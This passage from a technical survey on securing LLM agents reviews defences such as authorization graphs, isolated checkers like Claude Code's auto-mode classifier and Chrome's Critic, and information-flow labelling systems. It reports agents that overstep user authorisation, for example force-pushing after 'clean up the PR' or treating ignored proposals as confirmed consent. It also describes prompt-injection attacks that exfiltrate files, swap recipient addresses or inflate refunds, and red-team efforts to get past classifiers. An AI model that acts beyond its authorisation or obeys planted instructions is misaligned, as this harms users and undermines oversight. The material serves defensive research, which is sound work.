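Every term is 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the result 0. The term avail(*v*) is 1 if *v* uses the latest version of everything it depends on. *P*(*v*) is 1 if the nodes that should pass authority to *v* all have it. *b*(*v*) is 1 if the value is within the user's limit, and *q*(*v*) is 1 if the user has approved this version of the consequence. An $80 fare is within a $100 limit, but if the fare rises to $120, *b*(*v*) becomes 0. If the user pays a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate, they lose $152, and the agent needs separate approval for that loss, which lapses if the amount changes.

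When the agent proposes an action, the framework examines only the nodes that the action depends on. It blocks the action if it breaks a business rule the user can't override. If a fact is missing, the framework looks it up, and if a permission is missing, it asks the user for the smallest set of permissions needed. Otherwise it authorises the action, and it checks the versions again just before execution. Each authorisation has a limited number of uses, which prevents the agent from using an old approval to repeat an action.

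Wang and colleagues tested the graph with three models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with another model playing the customer. The agents made an unsafe change in 75 of the 492 runs without the graph and in 8 with it. Task success stayed level or rose in five of the six combinations of model and domain. In another test, the researchers changed permissions or facts just before recorded actions. Reusing old approvals without checking versions led to unsafe execution in 702 cases, while using the graph led to none. Asking for every approval again was just as safe but took far more work. When the user could give at most four answers, it reached a safe and correct outcome in 25% of cases, compared with 92% for the graph.

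The method requires a developer to specify, for each tool, what an action depends on and which sources are authoritative. In the recipient case, the user's contacts list could be authoritative, but the email should not be. The graph also relies on a trustworthy confirmation screen. Wang and colleagues tested instructions that change, not planted ones, so their results provide little evidence of how well the graph would resist an attacker.

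### When the user only says "yes"

When a user answers "yes" to an assistant's question, how much they have approved depends on how the assistant worded it. A "yes" to "Shall I send the October report to Dana at her work address?" is a complete instruction, while a "yes" to "Shall I take care of it?" is still a vague request.

Some questions can't be properly answered with a "yes". In 227 runs where an agent had stopped to ask something, Pochampally replied with the same short approval. The agent then made the proposed call after 97.5% of the 120 simple permission questions, 75% of questions that mixed a request for permission with a request for information, 65% of those that offered an alternative and 33% of those about timing. An approval can't supply a missing fact, so the agents that acted after a mixed question presumably filled it in themselves. Reviewers judged that all 40 of the post-approval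 calls they examined matched the intended action, so the guesses may have been good. A check before a high-impact action should still treat the open part of the question as unanswered.

The question a user answers may come from an attacker, as it did in Rehberger's memory demonstration. Google appears to have later adopted a check on such answers. SafeBreach inferred from trial and error that Gemini compared the user's last message with the assistant's last output to judge whether a simple "yes" made sense as approval for a powerful tool. The researchers found that they could satisfy this check even when the user didn't understand what they were approving, and Google confirmed a fix for this weakness in November 2025. Comparing the two messages shows whether the answer fits the question, but a check must also establish where the question came from and whether the user understood it. The user's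 understanding depends partly on a display that shows the true action.

An assistant can also mistake its own proposal for an instruction when the user never agreed to it. Chen and colleagues studied this in assistants that keep long-term memories. They draw on research on common ground, which holds that something one person says becomes shared only when there is enough evidence that the other has understood and accepted it. In their example, an assistant RSVPs to a party and adds that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user is free. One user agrees, while another ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. When an invitation arrives months later, the assistant should accept it without asking only for the user who agreed.

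The researchers built 160 such scenarios. In different versions of each, the user accepts the assistant's proposal, ignores it, limits it or later revises it, or the assistant never makes it. They scored agents on matched pairs, giving credit only when an agent acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. Across four models and several memory systems, no combination scored above 0.23. Giving agents the full conversation didn't solve the problem. Memory made it worse in two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When they stored an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

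The researchers address this with a ledger of arrangements between user and assistant. After each session, a model reads the new dialogue and updates the ledger. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, what it permits, its scope, the supporting dialogue and a status of confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected. The assistant's own proposals stay pending until the user accepts them.

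An execution gate checks the ledger before any tool call with side effects. The agent's model finds the relevant entry and judges how the action relates to it, and the gate then applies fixed rules. It allows an action that fits a confirmed arrangement, requires confirmation for one that rests on a pending or rejected proposal, and enforces any revision or limit. If the gate blocks a tool twice in a row, the agent loses access to that tool and has to reply to the user. For calls that pass, a further check retrieves six related exchanges from the original dialogue in case the ledger is incomplete.

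With these additions, scores rose in all ten combinations of two models and five memory conditions, to between 0.36 and 0.56. Agents carried out 8% to 13% of the actions that the user hadn't accepted or that fell outside the agreed scope, down from between 22% and 57%. The ledger's own contribution is less certain. Chen and colleagues compared the full system with one that applied the same rules to the original dialogue without a ledger. They made this comparison in one memory system, where the ledger raised DeepSeek's score from 0.27 to 0.44, but Qwen's smaller gain could have been due to chance.

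The system would need changes to defend against planted instructions. The gate doesn't block actions unrelated to any entry, so in the thank-you case, where the assistant has proposed nothing, it could let the file be sent. The later check of the dialogue might catch this, but the researchers didn't test planted content. If the gate itself fails, the call proceeds, whereas a security check should pause it. The ledger would also have to update after every turn to help with a question that was just asked, and its record of who proposed something should show when the idea came from an email.

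The standard for acceptance also needs to be stricter. When Chen and colleagues built their test conversations, they told the labelling model to count a bare "okay" or "thanks" as acceptance. That is a fair reading of everyday talk, but in a turn-boundary check it would turn a polite closing into approval of whatever the assistant had last proposed. However, their sample of 395 assistant proposals from real ChatGPT conversations suggests that requiring an explicit answer every time would interrupt many conversations. Users explicitly accepted only 7% of the proposals, while in 41% of cases they simply carried on in a way that built on the proposal. A check should therefore require an explicit answer only for high-impact actions that the user hasn't already requested.

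## Can the checker work without seeing untrusted text?

An email that misleads an agent can also mislead an auditor that reads it, such as the one Liu and his co-authors built. One remedy is to keep the email away from the auditor. A separate checker, usually a second LLM, receives the user's messages and the action the agent proposes, but none of the content that may have caused the proposal. It then decides whether the user's messages justify the action. In the thank-you case, this works as follows:

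1. The agent has summarised the email in turn 1. When the user says "thanks" in turn 2, it proposes a call that would send out the private file.
2. Before the call runs, the surrounding program makes a reduced copy of the transcript. It keeps the two user messages, the earlier call to the mail tool and the proposed call. It leaves out the email and the agent's summary.
3. The checker compares the proposed call with the user's messages. One asks for a summary and the other asks for nothing, so neither justifies sending a file, and the program blocks the call.

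The delay doesn't help the attacker here, because this checker doesn't receive the planted text in any turn, whereas the restriction in Bard lapsed when a new user message arrived. The program has to remove both the email and the agent's summary from the checker's input, because the summary can repeat the planted text. The checker doesn't need to recognise an attack, and it would block the same call if the agent had proposed it by mistake.

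If the agent's words are removed and the user replies "yes" to a question from the agent, the checker can't determine what the user agreed to. Showing it the agent's own wording could let planted text in, so it would be safer to have ordinary code write the question from the pending call, with the file and the address filled in, and show the same text to the user and the checker.

### Two designs in use

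Google built an isolated checker for the agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages and chooses the next action, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each choice. The Critic mainly checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action, never unfiltered web content. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and can try something else, or return control to the user if it keeps failing. A variant of the Critic vets any website new to the task before the browser opens it.

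Parker claims only that a web page cannot poison the Critic "directly". Page text could still reach it indirectly. If the agent copies text from a page into a form, the Critic will see that text if the metadata includes it. Leaving the text out is safer but gives the Critic less to judge. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) confirms that the Critic works from metadata alone in Chrome's auto browse feature, which also uses human approval for high-stakes steps. Neither Berschadski nor Parker gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the Critic approves a bad action or vetoes a good one.

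Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a classifier acts as the checker and makes most of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), simple reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go through it. The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second reasons about the same input before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

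The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out tool results because they can contain hostile text. It also strips out the agent's messages because the agent might argue for a bad action, for example by claiming the user had already approved it. When the developers put both kinds of text back, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, where an agent trying to help does more than the user authorised. When they instead removed the user's messages as well, leaving only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

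The classifier's instructions resemble the criteria in the previous section. They tell it to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It should treat "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction, and a request to clean up branches doesn't cover deleting them in bulk. If the user says "don't push", the restriction holds until the user lifts it in a later message, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*. The agent can't lift it by judging that a condition has been met. But the classifier rereads such restrictions from the transcript each time, so a restriction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation.

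By September 2026, the classifier also received the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This is safe only if no one can write to that file except the user and people the user trusts. Claude Code also uses ordinary code to collect some facts for the classifier. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. An isolated checker can therefore receive information about the world if trusted code decides what to pass on.

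### How often auto mode's classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

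The second stage reduced false alarms from about one call in 12 to one in 250, but it roughly tripled the misses. That may be a sensible tradeoff for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls a day. If a check runs only before high-impact actions, more false alarms may be acceptable, and its designer might prefer something closer to the first stage.

The 17% miss rate is also uncertain, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overeager actions that went unnoticed. None of the three sets directly measures resistance to planted instructions.

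In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated some sign of consent as covering the particular action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated that as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

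This diagnosis suggests that the thank-you case is one of the easier ones for an isolated checker, because almost nothing in the conversation resembles consent. It would be harder if the user had asked the agent a few turns earlier to send a different file to a colleague.

A checker can also correctly understand what the user consented to and still misjudge the action, because the text of a command doesn't always reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. The difference is in a project file that the command invokes, so a checker that reads only the command gets the same input in both cases.

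Wu and his colleagues tested auto mode with a different classifier model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so their results reflect the design more than Anthropic's own classifier. With auto mode, 14.8% of 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without any approval step. In 102 tasks where an innocent-looking command ran a tool containing hidden destructive code, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The runs without approval used a different surrounding program, so these comparisons are approximate.

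The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access. It then records what changed and gives a short report of the effects to an LLM, which allows the command or has Caper undo it. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same approver model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-code tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER.

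Caper's approver normally reads the conversation too, including tool outputs, so it isn't isolated. But on the hidden-code tasks, an approver given only the command and the report of its effects did even better, with 1.0% harm and no harmless commands blocked. The text-only checkers lacked a record of the effects on those tasks, and the approver didn't need the rest of the conversation. A trial run can't help with the thank-you case, because nobody can undo a sent email. Caper can show that a command tried to contact an outside server, but the approver must still decide whether the user wanted that.

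### The injection test

Anthropic made auto mode the default on three of its plans in August 2026, partly because of a study comparing it with 1,053 human testers. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also reports a test Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, using planted instructions.

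Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing fraud or phishing for passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, carried out 5.83% of the attacks with Codex's automatic reviewer and 19.03% without it.

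The result is weak evidence about the classifier itself, because the attacks hardly ever worked on Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, with an average success rate of 0.09%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and they were new to every model in the test. Repeated runs of one scenario also tend to end the same way, so the evidence is closer to 72 independent trials than to 720. Zero successes in 72 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

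The testers connected both products to the browser through their own software, so the tests left out any safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison. Anthropic mentions no attacks designed to take effect only after a later user message, so the zero result may not hold for delayed instructions.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

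In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) has a model turn the user's request into a plan once, then checks each call against the plan with ordinary code, so a second LLM doesn't have to judge every action. The model receives the request, the operator's standing instructions and the list of available tools. It writes the plan before the agent has read any tool output, so text planted in that output comes too late to change the plan.

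The plan is an intent graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*, Λ, Π, *R*). *V* is the set of goals that the request involves, and *E* is a set of arrows showing which goals must come before others. For each goal *v*, Λ(*v*) lists the permitted tools, Π(*v*) is a test that a call's arguments must pass, and *R*(*v*) says whether the agent may repeat the step. In outline, a call passes if the graph has a goal *v* that meets three conditions:

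- the agent has completed every goal that must come before *v*
- the tool is in Λ(*v*)
- the arguments pass Π(*v*).

In one of Shavit's examples, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their email addresses. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. An instruction planted in the event's description leads the agent to try to email the attacker, but the code blocks the call because sending email isn't in the plan. The check takes about six millionths of a second.

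Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs on 76 tasks he had set aside for testing. Without a defence, 45.7% of the attacks succeeded. The list of permitted tools reduced this to 10.2%, adding the tests on arguments reduced it to 5.5%, and adding the required order of steps reduced it to 3.3%. The full check also flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. Many of these false alarms came from the ordering rule, which raised the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 31.1% while lowering the attack success rate by 2.2 points.

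Shavit made the method more practical with two changes. He first exempted lookups in the user's own mail, calendar or files, which do no harm until the agent writes or sends something. He kept the check on fetching web pages because a web address can carry data out. With the exemption and no ordering rule, the check blocked a call in 8.8% of harmless tasks, and 4.3% of attacks reached their harmful step. It still flagged calls in about a quarter of harmless tasks for review. He then added a reasoning model that reviews flagged calls without reading any tool output. Across two versions of the check, the model cleared 22% to 25% of the remaining harmless calls and none of the more than 220 harmful calls in each version.

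Most of the method's protection comes from its simplest part. AgentDojo already included a similar filter, in which an LLM picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. On the same tasks, 6.5% of attacks got past this filter, and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as it did without a defence. Shavit doesn't claim to outperform it.

His figures also come from an old agent, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the replay assumes that a blocked agent won't find another route. When he ran a live test with GPT-5.2, the undefended agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs, so a defence had nothing to prevent. Results from Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that delayed instructions might have been a better test.

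For a turn-boundary check, the developer would also have to decide when a plan ends. A plan made from "thanks" should permit no actions. But if the user had asked the agent to email someone in turn 1 and the program kept that plan open, the agent would still have permission to send email in turn 2.

### The right action with the wrong details

An isolated checker lacks the evidence it needs in the recipient case. It sees the user's request to send Dana the report and a call that sends the report to an address. The call matches the request, the address may look plausible, and nothing in the reduced transcript shows that the address came from an email, so the checker could easily approve the call.

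Anthropic acknowledges that if an agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, its classifier can't tell whether the agent found the identifier in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepted this gap to make the classifier resistant to injection. Intent graphs have the same gap, because the planning model leaves a value unrestricted if the agent will have to look it up. In Shavit's graphs, 61% of the goals had no restriction on arguments.

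A stricter checker could reject any important value that the user hadn't typed. Claude Code does something similar for certain bulk deletions. If the target is a variable whose value came only from the output of an earlier command, the classifier blocks the deletion until the user names the exact path or the agent writes it into the command. Having the agent write out the path shows what it would delete, but not where the path came from. Girrens and Wang found that accepting only addresses and account numbers the user had typed would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

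A less disruptive solution is to have trusted code check the untrusted values. Anthropic lets developers attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier treats the note as information from the application. In the recipient case, a program could check the address against the user's contacts and pass only the result to the checker. This requires the developer to know in advance which values need checking and where to verify them.

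The problem goes well beyond addresses. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, presents a benchmark of what it calls task tampering, where planted content corrupts the task in progress instead of starting a new one. In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the platform's order record determines the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false claim that supports $1,074.99. If the agent believes the claim, it will still use the right tool to refund the right buyer, as the user asked, but it will refund $175 too much.

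The benchmark has 90 such cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. Each false claim targets one of six things the agent relies on: its objective, the rule for deciding, the available actions, their consequences, the meaning of something it has read, or the current situation. For the refund, the attacker could request the larger amount, invent a policy on repair costs, or state that the larger sum is already authorised. Including versions that combine several claims, there are 1,433 attacks, and the researchers ran them against five models.

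Without a defence, an average of 17.0% of attacks succeeded. Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls with rules written by an LLM, reduced this only to 15.4%, and the agent completed 74.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 95.3%. Another system, DRIFT, removes suspicious text and can also check tool calls against a plan. With DRIFT, 6.6% of attacks succeeded when it only removed text and 7.0% when it also checked the plan, so the plan check gave no further protection.

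In a closer look at two models, Progent and DRIFT's plan check blocked 11 of 173 tampered calls, with rates ranging from 0% to 9.7% depending on the system and model. All 11 blocks came from rules about arguments. The rules about which tools the agent could use blocked none, because each tampered call used a tool that the task needed.

Progent can update its rules from tool results, so it isn't fully isolated, and the researchers didn't test Chrome's Critic or auto mode. An isolated checker would probably do no better on these cases. It could infer from the user's request that the refund depends on the order record, but it couldn't see the record's contents. The only defence that stopped nearly all the attacks traces values to their sources. With that defence, the agent completed just 13% of ordinary tasks.

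### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can't write to an isolated checker directly but can influence what the agent proposes, which the checker reads. Shavit warns that an agent might copy text aimed at the reviewing model into a call's arguments. He instructs that model to treat arguments as untrusted data, but he didn't test whether a determined attacker could get around the instruction. Wu and his colleagues note that planted text could reach Caper's approver through the report of a command's effects, and they didn't test adaptive attackers either.

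Zhang and colleagues rewrote their attacks to avoid detection, but they tuned them against a separate detector, not the defences they were evaluating. False claims about the current state, or about the meaning of something the agent had read, remained harder to detect than false objectives. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on one choice of words, but it doesn't show how well the defences would hold up against an attacker trying to beat them.

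Google comes closer in its testing of Chrome. Parker describes automated systems that start with attacks written by security researchers, generate more with LLMs, and build malicious websites to test them on the agent. Engineers use the attacks' success rates to judge each change to the defences, but Google hasn't published those rates. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach.

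Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week exercise that is the closest thing to a published adaptive test of an isolated checker. Anthropic describes it in its August announcement. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, looked for attacks that the auto mode classifier missed, and shared a set of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and rules about where it may allow data to go.

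Apollo retested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The retest shows that the fixes worked on unfamiliar attacks, but Anthropic's account doesn't describe Apollo then designing new attacks against the improved classifier. An attacker who studied it might get more than 7% of attacks past it.

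## How is an action traced to its sources?

In the recipient case, an isolated checker can approve the wrong address because its input doesn't show where the address came from. The program around the agent can supply that information if it records the source of each piece of data and carries the record forward as the agent works. For any proposed action, the record should show which source supplied each value in the call and which source led the agent to propose the call.

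Most systems that record an action's sources build on information-flow control, which labels data and updates the labels as a program combines the data. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976.

### Integrity labels

An integrity label records how much the program trusts the source of a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two levels, trusted and untrusted. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) uses five, from most to least trusted: the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, output from trusted tools, output from untrusted tools, and tool descriptions. Tool descriptions rank last because an outside supplier may write them and could use them to mislead the agent.

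When the agent combines data, the result takes the lowest level among its sources. If *z* derives from *x* and *y*:

trust(*z*) = min(trust(*x*), trust(*y*))

A summary of a trusted note and an untrusted email counts as untrusted, even if every sentence in it comes from the note. This rule is cautious because nobody can tell from a model's input and output alone which parts of the input shaped the output.

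In the recipient case, with two levels and a report that the user wrote, the labels are as follows.

| Part of the call | Sources | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | The user's request in turn 2 | Trusted |
| Attachment | The user's report | Trusted |
| Covering message | The request and the report | min(trusted, trusted) = trusted |
| Recipient's address | The request, which names Dana, and the email | min(trusted, untrusted) = untrusted |
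| Call as a whole | All of the above | Untrusted |

One label for the whole call would show only that something in it is untrusted. Separate labels let the program set a different rule for each part. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, gives the example of a messaging tool that requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted but accepts untrusted text in the message. Under that rule, only Dana's address would make the program stop.

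Labels can also record who may read a piece of data. Combined data may then go only to people allowed to read all of its sources. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. If the user is the only permitted reader of the private file, this rule would stop the thank-you case without any tracing. But people often ask an agent to share something with a new reader, so Costa and colleagues also consider a looser policy that lets data go to a new reader if the decision to send it came from a trusted context.

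### What a new user message changes

The table assumes that the program knows which sources went into each part of the call. When one model reads the whole transcript and writes the whole call, the program doesn't know. The safe course is to give the entire context a single label and pass that label on to everything the model produces. In the thank-you case, the label changes like this:

1. The user asks for a summary. The context is trusted.
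2. The agent reads the email. The context becomes min(trusted, untrusted) = untrusted.
3. The user says "thanks". The context is min(untrusted, trusted) = untrusted.
4. The agent proposes to send the file. The call inherits the untrusted label, and the program blocks it.

The user's message adds a trusted source, but the email stays in the context. The restriction in Bard, however, in effect reset the label to trusted at step 3.

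Like any restriction that lasts the whole conversation, the program then also blocks actions that the user explicitly requests, such as sending a report to an address they typed. Costa and colleagues tested a basic GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. Averaged over the benchmark's four simulated settings, it completed 84% of tasks without label checks and 42% with them. Each task has only one user request. The agent would probably do worse in a long conversation, since the label stays untrusted once the agent has read an email.

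### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A more useful system must keep untrusted text out of the context in which the model chooses actions. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model chooses the tool calls without reading untrusted data, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool by name without reading their contents.

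CaMeL, which some of the researchers behind AgentDojo published in 2025, uses this division and fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. In the recipient case, a design of this kind would work as follows:

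1. The planner turns the request into two steps, which are to find Dana's address in the email and to send the report to it.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which the program stores with its source.
3. The program puts the address into the call.
4. Before the call runs, the program checks whether an email is an acceptable source for a recipient.

Text in the email can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the address, so the program still needs the final check.

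CaMeL makes an agent less flexible. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where no attack succeeded and the agent completed 53% of ordinary tasks, down from 79% without a defence. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, CaMeL again stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. It also took about nine times as long as an undefended agent. Wang, Li and Tian developed a competing system, and CaMeL's own developers might have configured it better. A total failure on open-ended tasks is still plausible, because the agent has to choose its next step based on what it has just found.

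Planning in advance is also harder in a conversation. A user who has seen a summary of three emails may say "reply to the second one". To understand that, the planner needs a record of what the agent displayed, but if the record includes the summary, untrusted text has reached the planner. The program could safely show the planner only a numbered list of variables, but then the planner couldn't follow a request such as "reply to the angry one" without help from the quarantined model. AgentDojo doesn't test follow-up requests like these.

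FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, compares the label of each field in a tool's result with the label of the context. It hides any less trusted field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, a sender's address that the mail server has authenticated might stay visible while the body of the email is hidden. The planner can then pass the variable to another tool, ask the quarantined model a question about it, or inspect it. Inspecting it reveals the content to the planner and makes the context untrusted from then on.

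FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to check their email for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The quarantined model first answers yes or no to whether there is a request, and the planner sees only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker might cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so the operator may decide to let such answers guide consequential actions.

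In the thank-you case, waiting until turn 2 would not help the attacker. If the email and its summary stayed in variables, no planted text reaches the planner in turn 2. If the planner inspected the email in turn 1, the context is still untrusted in turn 2 and the program blocks the call. This follows from the published algorithm, but the experiments didn't include a second user message.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
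|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

With checks on and no attack under way, FIDES completed 50% of ordinary tasks on average, eight points more than the basic agent. With OpenAI's o1, the gap grew to 16 points because o1 handled variables better. Many of the remaining failures were on tasks the checks are meant to block, including several banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it.

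The zeros in the last column need qualification. The researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields where AgentDojo places its attacks, but an operator can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. They also excluded attacks that only change the text the agent produces, so a planted line could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Finally, FIDES can require the values in a call to be trusted, but the test policies did not, so under those policies it could have sent Dana's report to the wrong address.

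Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, object to judging these systems only by how many tasks they complete. An undefended agent in a benchmark never has to ask permission, whereas commercial agents often ask before every consequential call. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the calls in each run that break the label policy and would need a person's approval. TCR@*k* is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most *k* such calls. Earlier studies had compared a defended agent's TCR@0 with an undefended agent's TCR@∞, which makes labels seem to have only drawbacks.

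The agent Prudentia adds to FIDES a planner that knows the label policy and must explain why it needs to inspect a variable before doing so. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks without user approval than FIDES did, and it reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. The gain might well be larger in a conversation, where one needless inspection affects every later turn.

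### Checking each value against the request

A value can pass a provenance check even if the user never asked for it. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source and there is no attack, but the summary goes to the wrong people.

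Their system, IntentFlow, concentrates on arguments that decide whom or what a call reaches, such as a recipient, an attachment, a file path or a web address. A model first turns the user's request into a list of what it authorises. An argument *a* with value *v* is safe only if it passes two tests:

safe(*a*, *v*) = authorised by the request(*a*, *v*) AND acceptable source(*a*, *v*)

A manually written directory maps phrases such as "my manager" to addresses. In the recipient case, IntentFlow would look up Dana there and compare the result with the address from the email. If Dana isn't listed, the strict version blocks the call and another version asks the user.

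Of 200 synthetic attacks, a check on sources alone let 101 through, a check on the request alone let 74 through, and IntentFlow let 24 through. IntentFlow wrongly blocked none of the 200 matching harmless tasks. The 24 attacks it missed all changed the wording of a message, event or file that went to the right place. It blocked all 134 attacks on a recipient, path or similar argument. On another 50 tasks where the wrong value came from a trusted source, the check on sources let all 50 through and IntentFlow let none through.

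The experiment gave IntentFlow a lot of help, including correct lists of what each user had authorised and the benchmark's record of which documents contained attacks. When a model wrote the lists for the 400 main tasks instead, no decision changed, but the researchers take this as a sign that the tasks were easy to interpret. They had also declared in advance which arguments matter. When a program had to infer this for unfamiliar tools, it missed about a quarter of the important ones, which would then have skipped the strict check. IntentFlow also accepts any value that appears word for word in the request, so pasted emails cause the same problem for it as for ToolFence's labels.

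IntentFlow checks each call separately and keeps no record of the conversation. If the user says in turn 1 that reports go only to Dana's work address and in turn 2 asks the agent to send the report, a list made from the second message alone would omit the restriction. A turn-boundary check would have to build the list from every instruction that still applies.

### Comparing the actual path with the authorised one

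The system that Wang and colleagues built, AuthGraph, states in advance where each important value should come from. It is unrelated to the Authorization Closure Graph. A planning model sees only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the expected steps and the permitted source of each value. A second model reads the full record of the run, including any planted text, and draws a graph of what the agent did. A checker then compares the two in three stages:

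1. If the agent has finished every planned step and calls a tool outside the plan, ordinary code blocks the call.
2. If an unexpected call comes earlier, an LLM judges whether it is a reasonable extra step.
3. If the tool is expected, the checker looks for each important value in the output of the tool that should have supplied it.

In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to book a flight and a hotel. An attacker has put a flight code into a hotel listing, and the agent tries to book with it. A filter that checks only which tool is called would allow this, because the agent is using the right booking tool. AuthGraph blocks the booking because the plan requires flight codes to come from the flight search results, and this code isn't in them.

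With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced successful attacks from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of ordinary tasks, down from 79% without a defence. On AgentDyn, successful attacks fell from 39% to 2% and completed tasks from 53% to 51%. When the check on values was removed, 18% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. AuthGraph nearly doubled the running time and used about four times as many tokens. It slowed the agent far less than CaMeL did, but the delay is still noticeable in an assistant that people talk to.

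AuthGraph identifies a value's source by tool, which is too coarse for the recipient case. If the plan requires Dana's address to come from the contacts list, AuthGraph will reject the one from the email. If the plan permits the mail-reading tool, AuthGraph will accept an address from any email, whether Dana or a stranger sent it. The researchers acknowledge a similar gap when an attacker corrupts the source that the plan names.

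AuthGraph also claims that planted text cannot influence the plan because the planning model never sees it, but this is true only of the first plan. For a request such as "reply to the urgent emails", AuthGraph extends the plan after the agent has read the inbox, and the planning model then sees the emails. A list of permitted tools limits what the extension can contain, but an attacker may still affect how the agent uses those tools.

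### Copied values and hidden causes

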